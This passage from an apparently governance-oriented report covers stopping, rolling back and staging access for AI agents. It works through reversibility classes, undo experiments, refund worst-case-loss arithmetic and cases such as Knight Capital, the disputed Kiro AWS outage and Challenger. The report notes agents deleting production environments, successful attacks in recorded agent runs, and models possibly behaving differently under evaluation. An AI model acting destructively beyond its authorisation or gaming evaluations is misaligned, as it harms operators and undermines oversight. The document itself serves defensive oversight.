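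| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act alone |

The software classifies each call by its worst effect and treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. A team can move some actions into a safer class by saving the old state first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. Saving a copy cannot make a disclosure restorable.

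The classes don't measure severity, so a board has to assess the size of the harm separately. A mistaken payment of $2 million may be compensable if the recipient is bound to return it, but it could still bankrupt the company that week.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers and rated 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and 31 restorable.

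The ratings are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

The disagreement was greatest over tools that the draft called restorable, the class that matters most to a team seeking approval. The sample included all 31 of these tools, and Sufi agreed about one of them, compared with 30 of the 34 irreversible tools in the sample. Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about who might have seen a change, but a board would be wise to treat "restorable" as a claim that the team still has to demonstrate.

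The share of tools that are irreversible is also a poor guide to how often agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of the actions had irreversible consequences, such as a message to someone outside the organisation. The two findings are compatible, since an agent may search a hundred files for every email it sends. But a low share of irreversible actions is not very reassuring when one call can delete a company's database.

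### Undoing a change without undoing other people's work

A snapshot is a copy of a file or system at one moment, and restoring it is the most obvious way to reverse a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague makes a legitimate edit between the snapshot and the restore.

The researchers used four versions of a small text file. An agent edited one paragraph, a colleague then edited another, and the researchers restored a snapshot from before the agent's edit. In all four versions, this erased both the agent's edit and the colleague's. A more cautious program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did. It protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge worked best. It compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague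 had edited the same line, the merge also left the decision to a person.

In the database experiment, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The row was lost, but the database matched its starting state exactly, so a test that checked only for that state would have passed.

Undo commands can also hit the wrong target. In Git, a program that developers use to track versions of their code, the researchers used a command that steps back from the latest saved change. A contributor had saved a change after the agent, so the command took the contributor's change off the branch and left the agent's where it was. (The contributor's file did survive on disk.)

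For a database, a safer method is to restore each old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. This method undid the agent's edits when other rows had since changed, and did nothing when the same row had changed. All these experiments used a few small, artificial files and databases, with edits made one after another. They show that such failures happen but don't measure how often, and they don't cover two people writing at the same moment.

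A team's rollback test should include an edit made after the agent's. An engineer lets the agent make a change, has a colleague make a different one, and then reverses the agent's change. The test passes only if the agent's change is gone and the colleague's is still there.

### What may need reversing

An agent can change settings and permissions as well as data, though teams usually think first of restoring data. The organisation may also need to replace the agent's model or want to return to its old way of working.

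If an agent gives the wrong group access to a folder, an administrator can revoke that access in seconds, but anyone in the group may have read the files by then. At Meta, unauthorised staff could have done so for nearly two hours. Only a log of who opened which files can establish whether the third requirement still holds.

Rollback may be impossible because the earlier model version is no longer available. OpenAI could withdraw a flawed update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it still had the previous version. A customer who rents a model does not control which versions are kept, and the supplier may have retired the old one. The customer can choose a fallback from another supplier, but prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so the fallback needs its own tests before anyone depends on it.

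Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause harm. Suppose a payment agent pays an invoice at 10:05, and engineers then reset it to its state at 10:00. The restored state doesn't include the payment, so the agent may make it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, an earlier system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

The human process that an agent replaced is probably the hardest part to restore in a rollback, and the part a technical review is most likely to miss. If an agent handles 3,000 refunds a month and a person needs five minutes for each, going back to manual work takes 250 hours a month, more than one full-time job. The people who used to do it may have moved to other teams or left, and newer staff may never have processed a refund by hand. A team can test this by switching the agent off for a day and counting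 how many refunds its staff complete.

### Knight Capital

Going back to the old version of a program can make things worse. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges and, as far as the record shows, used no AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong on 1 August 2012, and the account that follows comes from its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

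Knight had written new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was also broken, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to detect when an order was complete and had not tested Power Peg since.

In late July 2012 a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it received no signal to stop.

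The staff could see something was wrong but didn't know why. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flagged orders kept coming, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

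Knight's staff returned seven servers to an earlier version of the code, but customers' orders still carried a flag whose meaning had changed, and the old code interpreted it the old way. A rollback has to cover everything that changed together, including the settings and the format of incoming requests. Knight could have found the problem beforehand by removing the new code from a test server and sending that server one flagged order.

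It would have been safer for Knight to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and had none. A board should ask for separate ways to stop the agent immediately and to reverse what it has done. Neither would have cancelled the trades Knight had already made with other firms.

Under Statement 36 of the Australian Government's general AI standard, agencies should have a rollout and rollback strategy that safeguards data, and should test a new version before sending it traffic. They should also have software that automatically restores the last stable version after failures they have defined in advance. For any other failure, people analyse the problem and decide what to do.

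These criteria are sensible, though they are worded as recommendations. They also depend heavily on what counts as "stable". An automatic rollback at Knight would have done the same damage as the manual one, only sooner, because the earlier version was not stable with the new orders. An agency should run the old version against current requests before treating it as stable.

### Recovery point and recovery time

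Organisations set targets for both recovery point and recovery time. The recovery point is the moment to which a team can restore its data, so it determines how much recent work is lost. The recovery time is how long the team needs to get the system working again.

Suppose a shop takes 40 orders an hour and makes a backup at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00. At 11:30 its agent starts to write wrong addresses into the order database, and the staff notice at 13:00. The noon backup already contains wrong addresses, so they have to use the one from 6:00. They lose seven hours of orders, 280 in total, including 220 that came in before the errors began. The restore takes three hours, and the shop is running again at 16:00.

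If a rule allowed four hours for a restore and fifteen minutes of lost data, this shop would meet the time limit but not the data limit. It makes a backup every six hours. When a disk fails, staff notice immediately, so the shop loses at most about six hours of data. It could lose more after a wrong address is entered, even if it has told its board that six hours is the maximum, because nobody may notice the error until the next backup has copied it.

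To meet the fifteen-minute limit, the shop could keep a continuous record of changes, which many databases support. Engineers could then rebuild the data as it stood at 11:29. They would still lose the 60 orders from the next hour and a half unless they could re-enter them from payment records or the audit log.

Errors are harder to reverse when they are discovered late. If the shop keeps its backups for 14 days and someone discovers the mistake on day 20, every remaining backup contains it. Even an older copy wouldn't help much, since restoring it would erase almost three weeks of good orders. The team would have to find and correct the wrong records one by one, which is possible only with a log of what the agent changed. An agent without a reliable log may therefore fail the rollback condition too, even with excellent backups.

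### Independent backups and restore drills

A backup is independent if the fault that destroys the original can't destroy the copy. PocketOS lost its usable backups along with its database because both were on the same volume. Backups should be in a separate account, with credentials that the agent can't reach, and ideally the storage should block all deletions for a fixed period. A replica that continuously syncs with the live database isn't an independent backup, because it copies deletions too.

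A backup that nobody has restored may not work. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared, along with several hundred days of work. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season.

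TV4 disputes this. The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, lists the broadcaster's statements in order. TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Later TV4 said it had investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the denial on 19 October.

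The chief executive of Mastiff, the company that ran the server, declined to comment, so the company has not given its own account. "The human factor" could still describe a person who gave an agent too much access, although TV4's wording seems meant to exclude that. This evidence is too weak to count the case as a deletion by an agent. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reaches much the same view.

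The failed backup is better established, because TV4 confirms it. It would have mattered just as much if an editor had caused the loss by mistake. The production team can recover the season only by editing it again from the surviving raw footage, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

A restore drill would probably have exposed the fault. An engineer, preferably not the one who built the backup system, picks a recent copy and restores it to an isolated machine. A colleague times the work and checks the result against records they already know. For a television edit, that means opening the project and playing it, since a file can have the right name and size and still be useless. The team should repeat the drill after any change to the storage, and the board should see the measured times instead of the targets.

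Drills carry a small risk. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend recovery test with test data. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using that data to generate automatic quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight added a check of the test data to its list and made two changes to the system involved, but didn't ask more broadly whether its controls would stop erroneous orders. A drill should end with someone confirming that every system is back on live data.

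### Actions that nobody can undo

Read strictly, this stop condition would forbid an agent from sending any email. Critics can fairly object that this would rule out much of what makes agents useful.

An irreversible action can be acceptable if the team has limited its worst-case loss, meaning the most damage the system could do before someone notices and stops it. Four measures can help limit this loss, but each is incomplete.

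A delay window holds a message for, say, ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour window for deleted volumes works the same way. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the message before the window closes. If an agent sends 200 messages an hour, nobody will read them all, and the messages that most need checking may be the urgent ones that can't wait.

Caps limit the number or value of an agent's actions, like the hourly limit on the pricing agent, and they have to stop the agent automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring tool didn't display it. Caps also do little to control what the agent sends, since one email with the whole customer list attached is within any limit on the number of emails.

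Requiring prior approval gives a person the chance to stop an action before it happens, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Experience doesn't obviously solve this problem. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, CFA UK's repost of Anthropic findings, reports that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often. They also interrupt the agent more often, which is a reasonable way to supervise reversible work but can't undo a message that has already been sent.

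Requiring approval only for actions that can't be undone should reduce the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of an agent from two public test collections, working out where different rules would have paused it. Their own rule required approval before any action that was compensable or worse. Once the agent had read data, any call that could send information out also counted as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. They compared this with a simpler rule that required approval before every write.

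In 29 of the runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions, and the simpler rule 18. The difference came entirely from treating a web page fetch as a possible leak. In 1,209 runs with no attack, their rule would have led to 1,904 approval requests and the simpler one to 1,895, or about one and a half per run for either. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore caught more attacks but didn't reduce the approvers' work. A third rule, which required approval only for high-severity actions, would have cut the requests to 1,087 but paused only nine of the 29 actions.

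All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no agent ran again under the new rules. The results can't show what an agent would have done after a pause, or whether a person would have refused. They suggest that a board relying on approval alone can't expect both few requests and good coverage.

The last resort is compensation, which means taking a second action to offset the first. A refund returns a wrong charge but not any overdraft fee the charge caused. A second email can correct a mistake in the first, but the recipient may already have acted on the mistake. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company has to ask for the money back, and the supplier may refuse or have gone out of business.

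The measures work better together, particularly when the team has also narrowed what the agent can do. For example, an agent that sends delivery updates might be able to fill in only an order number and a status, and write only to the address on the order. It can send at most 60 messages an hour, and an employee checks a sample every two hours. At worst, 120 customers get a wrong update before the check, and the shop sends them a correction. Most boards could accept that, even though the shop can't recall the messages.

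If the same agent could read the full customer table and send any text to any address, one message could disclose every customer's details. No cap, delay or apology would reliably make up for this. The board should refuse this version until the team removes either the agent's access to the table or its ability to write to any recipient.

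## Lifting a stop in stages, and reimposing it

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. The support team asks the review board to let the assistant issue refunds as well, at any hour and without a person involved. The shop handles about 100 refunds a day, averaging £25, and few exceed £50.

The team's application describes a payment key that can issue refunds of up to £500 each and export the customer list. The payment service accepts at most 80 refunds an hour from this key. Only the assistant's own software keeps a log, and staff compare refunds with orders every six hours. The shop can't reverse a refund once it has been sent.

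The board refuses because the assistant would have live write access, excessive privileges, an unreliable log and no way to roll back changes. To tell the team what would change its answer, the board has to work out how much the assistant could cost the shop.

### Worst-case loss

For refunds, the calculation is simple:

worst-case loss = largest refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops the assistant

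The application gives £500 × 80 × 6, or £240,000, without taking the assistant's accuracy into account. The shop would lose this much if every refund were wrong and as large as the key allows, which could happen if a fraudster found a message that always works.

The team returns with a £50 cap and a program that compares each refund with the order and warehouse records and stops the assistant within 15 minutes if they don't match. The worst-case loss is now £50 × 80 × 0.25, or £1,000. The lower cap alone would have reduced it to £24,000, and the faster stop alone to £10,000.

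| Condition | What it changes | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive privileges | The largest refund, and whether other kinds of loss are possible | The key allows £500 when £50 would do, and it can export the customer list |
| Missing audit log | The hours until someone stops the assistant | Staff find errors after six hours, or never if the log omits them |
| Live write access | The refunds per hour | 80, or none if the assistant can only draft refunds for staff |
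| No way to roll back | The share of the loss that the shop can't recover | All of it |

The formula leaves out the customer list, because a refund cap doesn't limit the damage from exporting it. The team has to remove the export permission before it can rely on the £1,000 figure.

The figure is also correct only if the program can detect a bad refund. If a customer sends back a box of bricks and the warehouse scans it in as a returned kettle, the records match and nothing stops the assistant. At 80 refunds of £50 an hour, undetected fraud could cost £96,000 a day. The board therefore adds a daily limit of £3,000, which the payment service enforces. The limit covers an ordinary day's refunds and caps the loss from a fraud that nobody notices for a week at £21,000.

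### Which safeguards can replace others

A lower cap can make up for a slower stop. A £100 cap with a stop after seven and a half minutes also gives £1,000, so the board can let the team choose whichever is easier to build.

The assistant still needs both a cap and a log. Without a reliable log, the number of hours in the formula has no limit, and a log shortens that time only if a person or program reads it and can stop the assistant.

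Holding each refund for an hour before payment can replace a rollback, but only if the shop finds errors within that hour. With a 15-minute stop, staff could cancel every bad refund before it was paid. If staff checked only every six hours, they could cancel only the last hour's refunds. At the original £500 cap, the shop would save £40,000 and lose the other £200,000.

Human approval is a poor replacement for any of these controls. At 80 refunds an hour, an approver has 45 seconds for each, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even without that time pressure. The board can count approval as slowing the assistant down, but should still calculate the worst-case loss as if the approver clicked "yes" every time.

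### How much a clean trial proves

The team now runs a trial in which the assistant decides 300 refunds and staff find no errors. How low an error rate does that show?

If the true error rate is p and the refunds are independent of one another, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The board can look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

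Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because an assistant with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the trial.

For 300 clean refunds, the bound on the error rate is 1%. At the full rate of 80 refunds an hour, or 1,920 a day, a 1% error rate means about 19 wrong refunds a day. The assistant may be much better than that, but the trial can't show it. Those 19 errors would cost at most £950 a day with a £50 cap and £9,500 with a £500 cap, so the same trial might justify the lower cap but not the higher one.

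The shop would need about 5,800 clean refunds, or 58 days' worth at its usual volume, to bring the bound down to one error a day at full rate. Only checked refunds count towards the total. If staff check a random tenth of 6,000 refunds, n is 600 and the bound is 0.5%.

Several things can make the true error rate higher than the bound:

- **Dependent cases.** If the 300 refunds came from 30 product recalls, and the assistant treats every refund in a recall alike, the shop has really run 30 trials. The bound is then about 10%.
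- **Hostile inputs.** A trial with ordinary customers doesn't measure what happens when a fraudster tries fifty wordings and then reuses the one that works.
- **Unlogged actions.** A clean trial only means that staff found no errors. If they would have found only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. A completeness test on the log is therefore part of the trial.
- **A changed model.** The 300 refunds are evidence about the model that decided them. If the supplier replaces it, n goes back to zero.

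The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents based on language models may behave differently while someone is evaluating them. Trial refunds should therefore look the same to the assistant as real ones.

### Access in stages

The five-country guidance recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing them after failures. It doesn't say how much evidence should justify each step. The board could use a plan like this one, with invented numbers:

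| Stage | What the assistant may do | Worst-case loss | Evidence needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | Draft decisions, which staff see only after making their own | £0 | The payment service refuses a refund sent with the assistant's key |
| 2. Approved | Issue up to 10 refunds an hour, each approved by a person | £125 | 300 clean drafts, and passes in tests of the £50 cap, the log and the 15-minute stop |
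| 3. Limited | Issue up to 20 refunds an hour alone | £250 | 1,000 clean refunds in stage 2, and approvers who reject planted bad requests |
| 4. Full | Issue up to 80 refunds an hour alone | £1,000 | 6,000 clean refunds in stage 3, all checked |

The £50 cap applies throughout, and staff always handle larger refunds. At 100 refunds a day, the assistant would reach stage 4 after about 73 days. Checking 6,000 refunds at two minutes each would take 200 hours of staff time, which may be more than full access is worth to the shop. The shop could sensibly stop at stage 3, since 20 refunds an hour already covers its normal volume.

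Requiring a perfect record can hold back a good assistant, since one with a true error rate of one in 10,000 still has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 6,000 refunds. The board can allow for this by accepting one error in a longer trial. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so about 9,500 refunds with one mistake give the same assurance as 6,000 with none.

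Each stage also needs exit criteria. The limits allow for mistakes such as a wrong £30 refund, so the board might move the assistant back one stage only after two such errors in any 1,000 refunds. A refund above the cap or missing from the log is more serious because it means a stop condition has returned. The assistant should then immediately lose its ability to issue refunds, however low its error rate, and start again in shadow mode once the team has fixed the fault.

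IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, suggests rolling out agents gradually by controlling who uses them, which tools they have and which systems they can reach. Its main example is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, which introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026.

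In the first phase, GovTech let only its own employees use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. Employees couldn't connect the agents to outside tools through MCP servers. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, tried out a way of connecting to approved servers, and had testers attack it. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the account, extends access to developers in other agencies and then to contractors.

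GovTech built the controls for the second phase before widening access, which is the right order. But the account includes no error rates and no threshold that the first phase had to meet, so an outsider can't tell what result would have kept GovTech in that phase. According to the account, GovTech will also consider user demand as well as risk when choosing which further tools to allow, which could be sensible.

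An organisation can also divide access by type of action. Dayos, which sells business automation, did this with its own IT help desk. IMDA reports that Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles the easiest 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to production and security settings.

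Dayos's classification of password resets and access requests looks doubtful. It puts them in the easiest group because it considers them fully reversible, and the user confirms the agent's proposal. But an impostor who asks for someone else's password reset will also confirm it, and Waghmare and Sufi class changes to who has access as hard to recover from. Dayos may have identity checks that the case study omits, but a board should ask about them before accepting that these actions are reversible.

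### When approval lapses

Four months after the shop reaches stage 4, its supplier releases a new model. The support team wants to switch that afternoon because the new model is cheaper and scores higher on every benchmark.

The worst-case loss is still £1,000, since the payment service enforces the cap and hourly limit whatever model is running. The evidence about the error rate doesn't apply to the new model, which should therefore start in shadow. Meanwhile, the shop can keep the old model at stage 4 or, if the supplier has withdrawn it, have staff issue the refunds.

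Different changes call for different checks:

| Change | What the board needs again |
|---|---|
| New model | New evidence about errors, starting in shadow |
| New tool or permission | A test of the forbidden calls, and a new worst-case loss |
| Higher cap or hourly limit | A new worst-case loss, and a decision on whether the existing trial is long enough |
| New wording in the assistant's instructions | A small trial on past refunds |
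| New returns policy or kind of product | New evidence about errors on the affected refunds |

IMDA lists similar triggers, including technical changes, changes in the business or the law, odd behaviour and falling performance. It suggests a light review for refinements to a prompt, a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. The light review is reasonable here because new wording can't raise the cap, though it can still make the assistant wrong more often, for instance if someone rewrites the returns policy in its instructions and drops the word "unopened".

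The assistant's model or permissions can change without the shop deciding to change them. A supplier may update the model under the same name, or a colleague may add permissions to a role that the assistant's key inherits. The shop should record the exact model version and the key's permissions every day, and automatically stop refunds if either differs from what the board approved.

Stopping has to be automatic in other cases too, because the 15-minute figure holds only if stopping works at three in the morning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. IMDA suggests reviewing less urgent alerts at a scheduled time and, for urgent ones, halting the agent until a person has looked at the problem. The shop could halt refunds after any mismatch with the order records, or if the assistant tries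 the same refused refund five times.

The team should measure the stopping time with a drill. When nobody else is at work, an engineer sends a refund that doesn't match its order and records when the payment service starts rejecting the assistant's requests. If that takes 40 minutes, the worst-case loss at stage 4 is about £2,700, and the board should base its decision on that figure.

The five-country guidance also suggests giving agents trust scores and lowering them after odd behaviour. A falling score is a good reason to reduce access, but it would be risky to let a rising score increase access automatically, since a patient fraudster could build up a good record with small honest purchases. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy but high confidence never waives a check. For the shop, this means software can move the assistant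 down a stage, but only the board can move it up.

In a design by He and Yu, a gateway marks every approval it issues with the current number of a counter, such as 7. If something goes wrong, a controller can withdraw many approvals at once by raising the counter to 8, because the program that carries out the actions then refuses anything marked 7. If that program can't find out the current number, it refuses the riskier actions. In a prototype on a single workstation, 95% of counter changes arrived within 12.4 milliseconds. Withdrawing approvals can't recover a refund that has already gone out.

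Automatic suspension also makes customers wait longer and requires staff to take over at short notice. For refunds this is an inconvenience, but Zabolotnii points out that a system that stops whenever it is unsure can delay medical care. A hospital would need a safe fallback, and someone responsible for it, before adopting such a rule.

### Checks before each refund

Approving a stage doesn't make every refund in that stage correct. A customer might qualify for a refund at 10:00 but not at 10:05, because a colleague refunded the order by phone in between. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want a central program to verify an agent's identity and authority at each request.

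The design from Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, goes further and also requires signed evidence that the facts behind the action are true. The assistant can plan however it likes, but it has no authority to issue a refund. At the shop, the design would work like this:

1. The assistant tells a separate program, the hub, that it wants to refund £42 on order 7031. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
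2. The assistant asks the payment service to confirm that the customer paid £42 and hasn't had a refund. It asks the warehouse system to confirm that the item came back. Each system signs its answer with its own secret key, and the signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts and refuses the refund unless the rule allows it.
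4. If the refund passes, the hub issues it, or gives the assistant a token that works only for this refund. It records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

The assistant can't forge the evidence, because it doesn't have the other systems' keys. A customer who persuades the assistant that the kettle is in the post gets nothing until the warehouse confirms it. The assistant also can't reuse evidence from an earlier refund, because the identifier wouldn't match.

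Salfeld-Nebgen's own examples are a software release and a prescription for a controlled drug. A release needs, among other things, passing tests, two approvals and a clean security scan. In the sample evidence, the testing system signs a statement that the tests passed, but the statement doesn't include the software version tested. A refund system should include the order number and amount in every signed answer, so that evidence about one order can't be used for another.

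The design has several limits, most of which Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. A signature shows which system gave an answer but doesn't make the answer true, so the box of bricks would still get through. The facts can change between the check and the payment, although a short expiry time reduces that risk. The hub also doesn't catch a harmful plan made up of permitted steps. A fraudster who wanted £400 could make eight false claims of £50 on different orders, and each would pass unless the rule also limited the total per customer. Collecting evidence takes time and engineering work, so the design suits payments better than routine lookups.

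Salfeld-Nebgen provides working code and examples but does not measure how many bad actions the design stops. He and Yu did test a similar system of theirs, which uses signed certificates. They wrote 500 proposed actions, such as firewall changes and data exports, and three engineers labelled the correct decision for each. The system sent 96.8% of the actions to the right level of review and needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than having people approve every action. Its rate of unsafe approvals was 0.4%.

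The system mostly agreed with the engineers, but the target systems were simulated, and the prototype's 2,500 requests were the same 500 actions run five times. Repeating an action helps measure speed, but it doesn't independently test whether the system decides correctly. Even if the system had approved nothing unsafe, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe approvals would have been 0.6%, based on 500 cases, rather than the 0.12% that 2,500 independent cases would give.

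The hub also has to combine its checks correctly. Zabolotnii gives an example from a software vendor's documentation, in which a program adds up three weighted risk scores and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38, so it gets through. If each check scores 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, any single failure is enough to block the action only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With the vendor's weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower.

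Zabolotnii tested this on constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to write a file. With the vendor's settings, the total score let through 56 of the 63 cases that the checks should have blocked outright. Requiring every check to pass blocked all 63, and so did a total score with a low enough threshold.

The result was much worse when Zabolotnii had another company's AI model write new cases from the policy, without access to the code. Of its 79 violations, 35 got through, whether the program required every check to pass or used the well-tuned score. Some of these were disputable, such as fake passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose. With those and other special cases excluded, 16 of 62 still got through, including passwords split across several lines, which none of the checks could recognise.

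A shop that tests its refund rules only on frauds its own staff have thought of would probably also overestimate how well the rules work. The board should ask people outside the team to write some of the attempts, and should keep those from the team until the rules are final.

The same proposal limits a person's approval to the exact request they saw and to the rules and software versions in force at the time. If an employee approves a £42 refund and the assistant changes it to £48, the approval no longer counts. An approval still counts after the employee goes home. If nobody is available to review a request, it waits or fails, and never goes through by default.

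Zabolotnii ran 18 short scenarios to check this part of the design. The full version handled all 18 as intended, while a version that kept old approvals after something had changed handled 13. The same person wrote the scenarios and the expected answers, so this shows only that the program follows its own rules. The staged trial would have to test whether those rules reduce wrong refunds in a working shop.

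## Pressure to expand use, and who may override a stop

The shop may find it hard to keep its refund assistant at 20 refunds an hour, even though it needs no more. If the finance director has already cut two support jobs from next year's budget because the assistant was due to get full access, and the board then refuses it, the shop will have no money budgeted for those jobs. A year earlier, the same refusal would only have meant passing up a saving.

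Usage targets have a similar effect. A manager who has promised that AI will handle 60% of refunds by December has a reason to treat the remaining checks as a formality. A launch date adds to this pressure, as does the fear of losing customers to a rival shop that offers instant refunds.

A successful pilot is a more awkward source of pressure because it also provides evidence. The board can learn about the error rate from a thousand clean refunds, but not whether the payment key can still export the customer list. After months without trouble, anyone who asks about the key will sound pedantic.

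### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter.

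Amazon disputed the story in a blog post on 20 February 2026. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

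The two accounts of the cause are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which amounts to excessive privileges. The Financial Times text quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that staff treated AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that was normally required. Whether this counts as an AI failure matters to Amazon's reputation, but a board that tested the agent's permissions would have had grounds to refuse either way.

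Amazon reportedly had a target for its developers' use of AI, and Gizmodo reports that the company steered staff towards Kiro over outside tools such as Claude Code. These facts don't explain why the engineer let Kiro change a production system, but a team under a usage target gets credit for every task it hands to an agent, including tasks that a second approval would slow down. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

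AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. In March, in a second rebuttal about outages on its shopping site, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both statements can be true if the AWS review applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI. Amazon says that only one of the shopping-site incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

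### The Challenger launch

A team can usually get round a stop rule without repealing it. It can narrow what the rule covers, as AWS did if an agent's changes really skipped the usual second approval. It can also keep renewing a temporary waiver, or shift the burden of proof so that objectors have to prove danger. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 involved all three. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its seven crew, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal.

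According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had classed the O-rings since December 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after an earlier flight came back with a damaged seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, placed a constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the officials at the top two levels of the launch decision, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

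The way NASA classified the damage also hid it. Projects had to log every flight anomaly and report it to Aldrich's office, but the booster project didn't count O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the problem, but the commission found no mention of the erosion in several inches of readiness paperwork for the launch.

On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed the weather with NASA by telephone. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). No O-ring had flown colder than 53°F (12°C), and cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy rejected its reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

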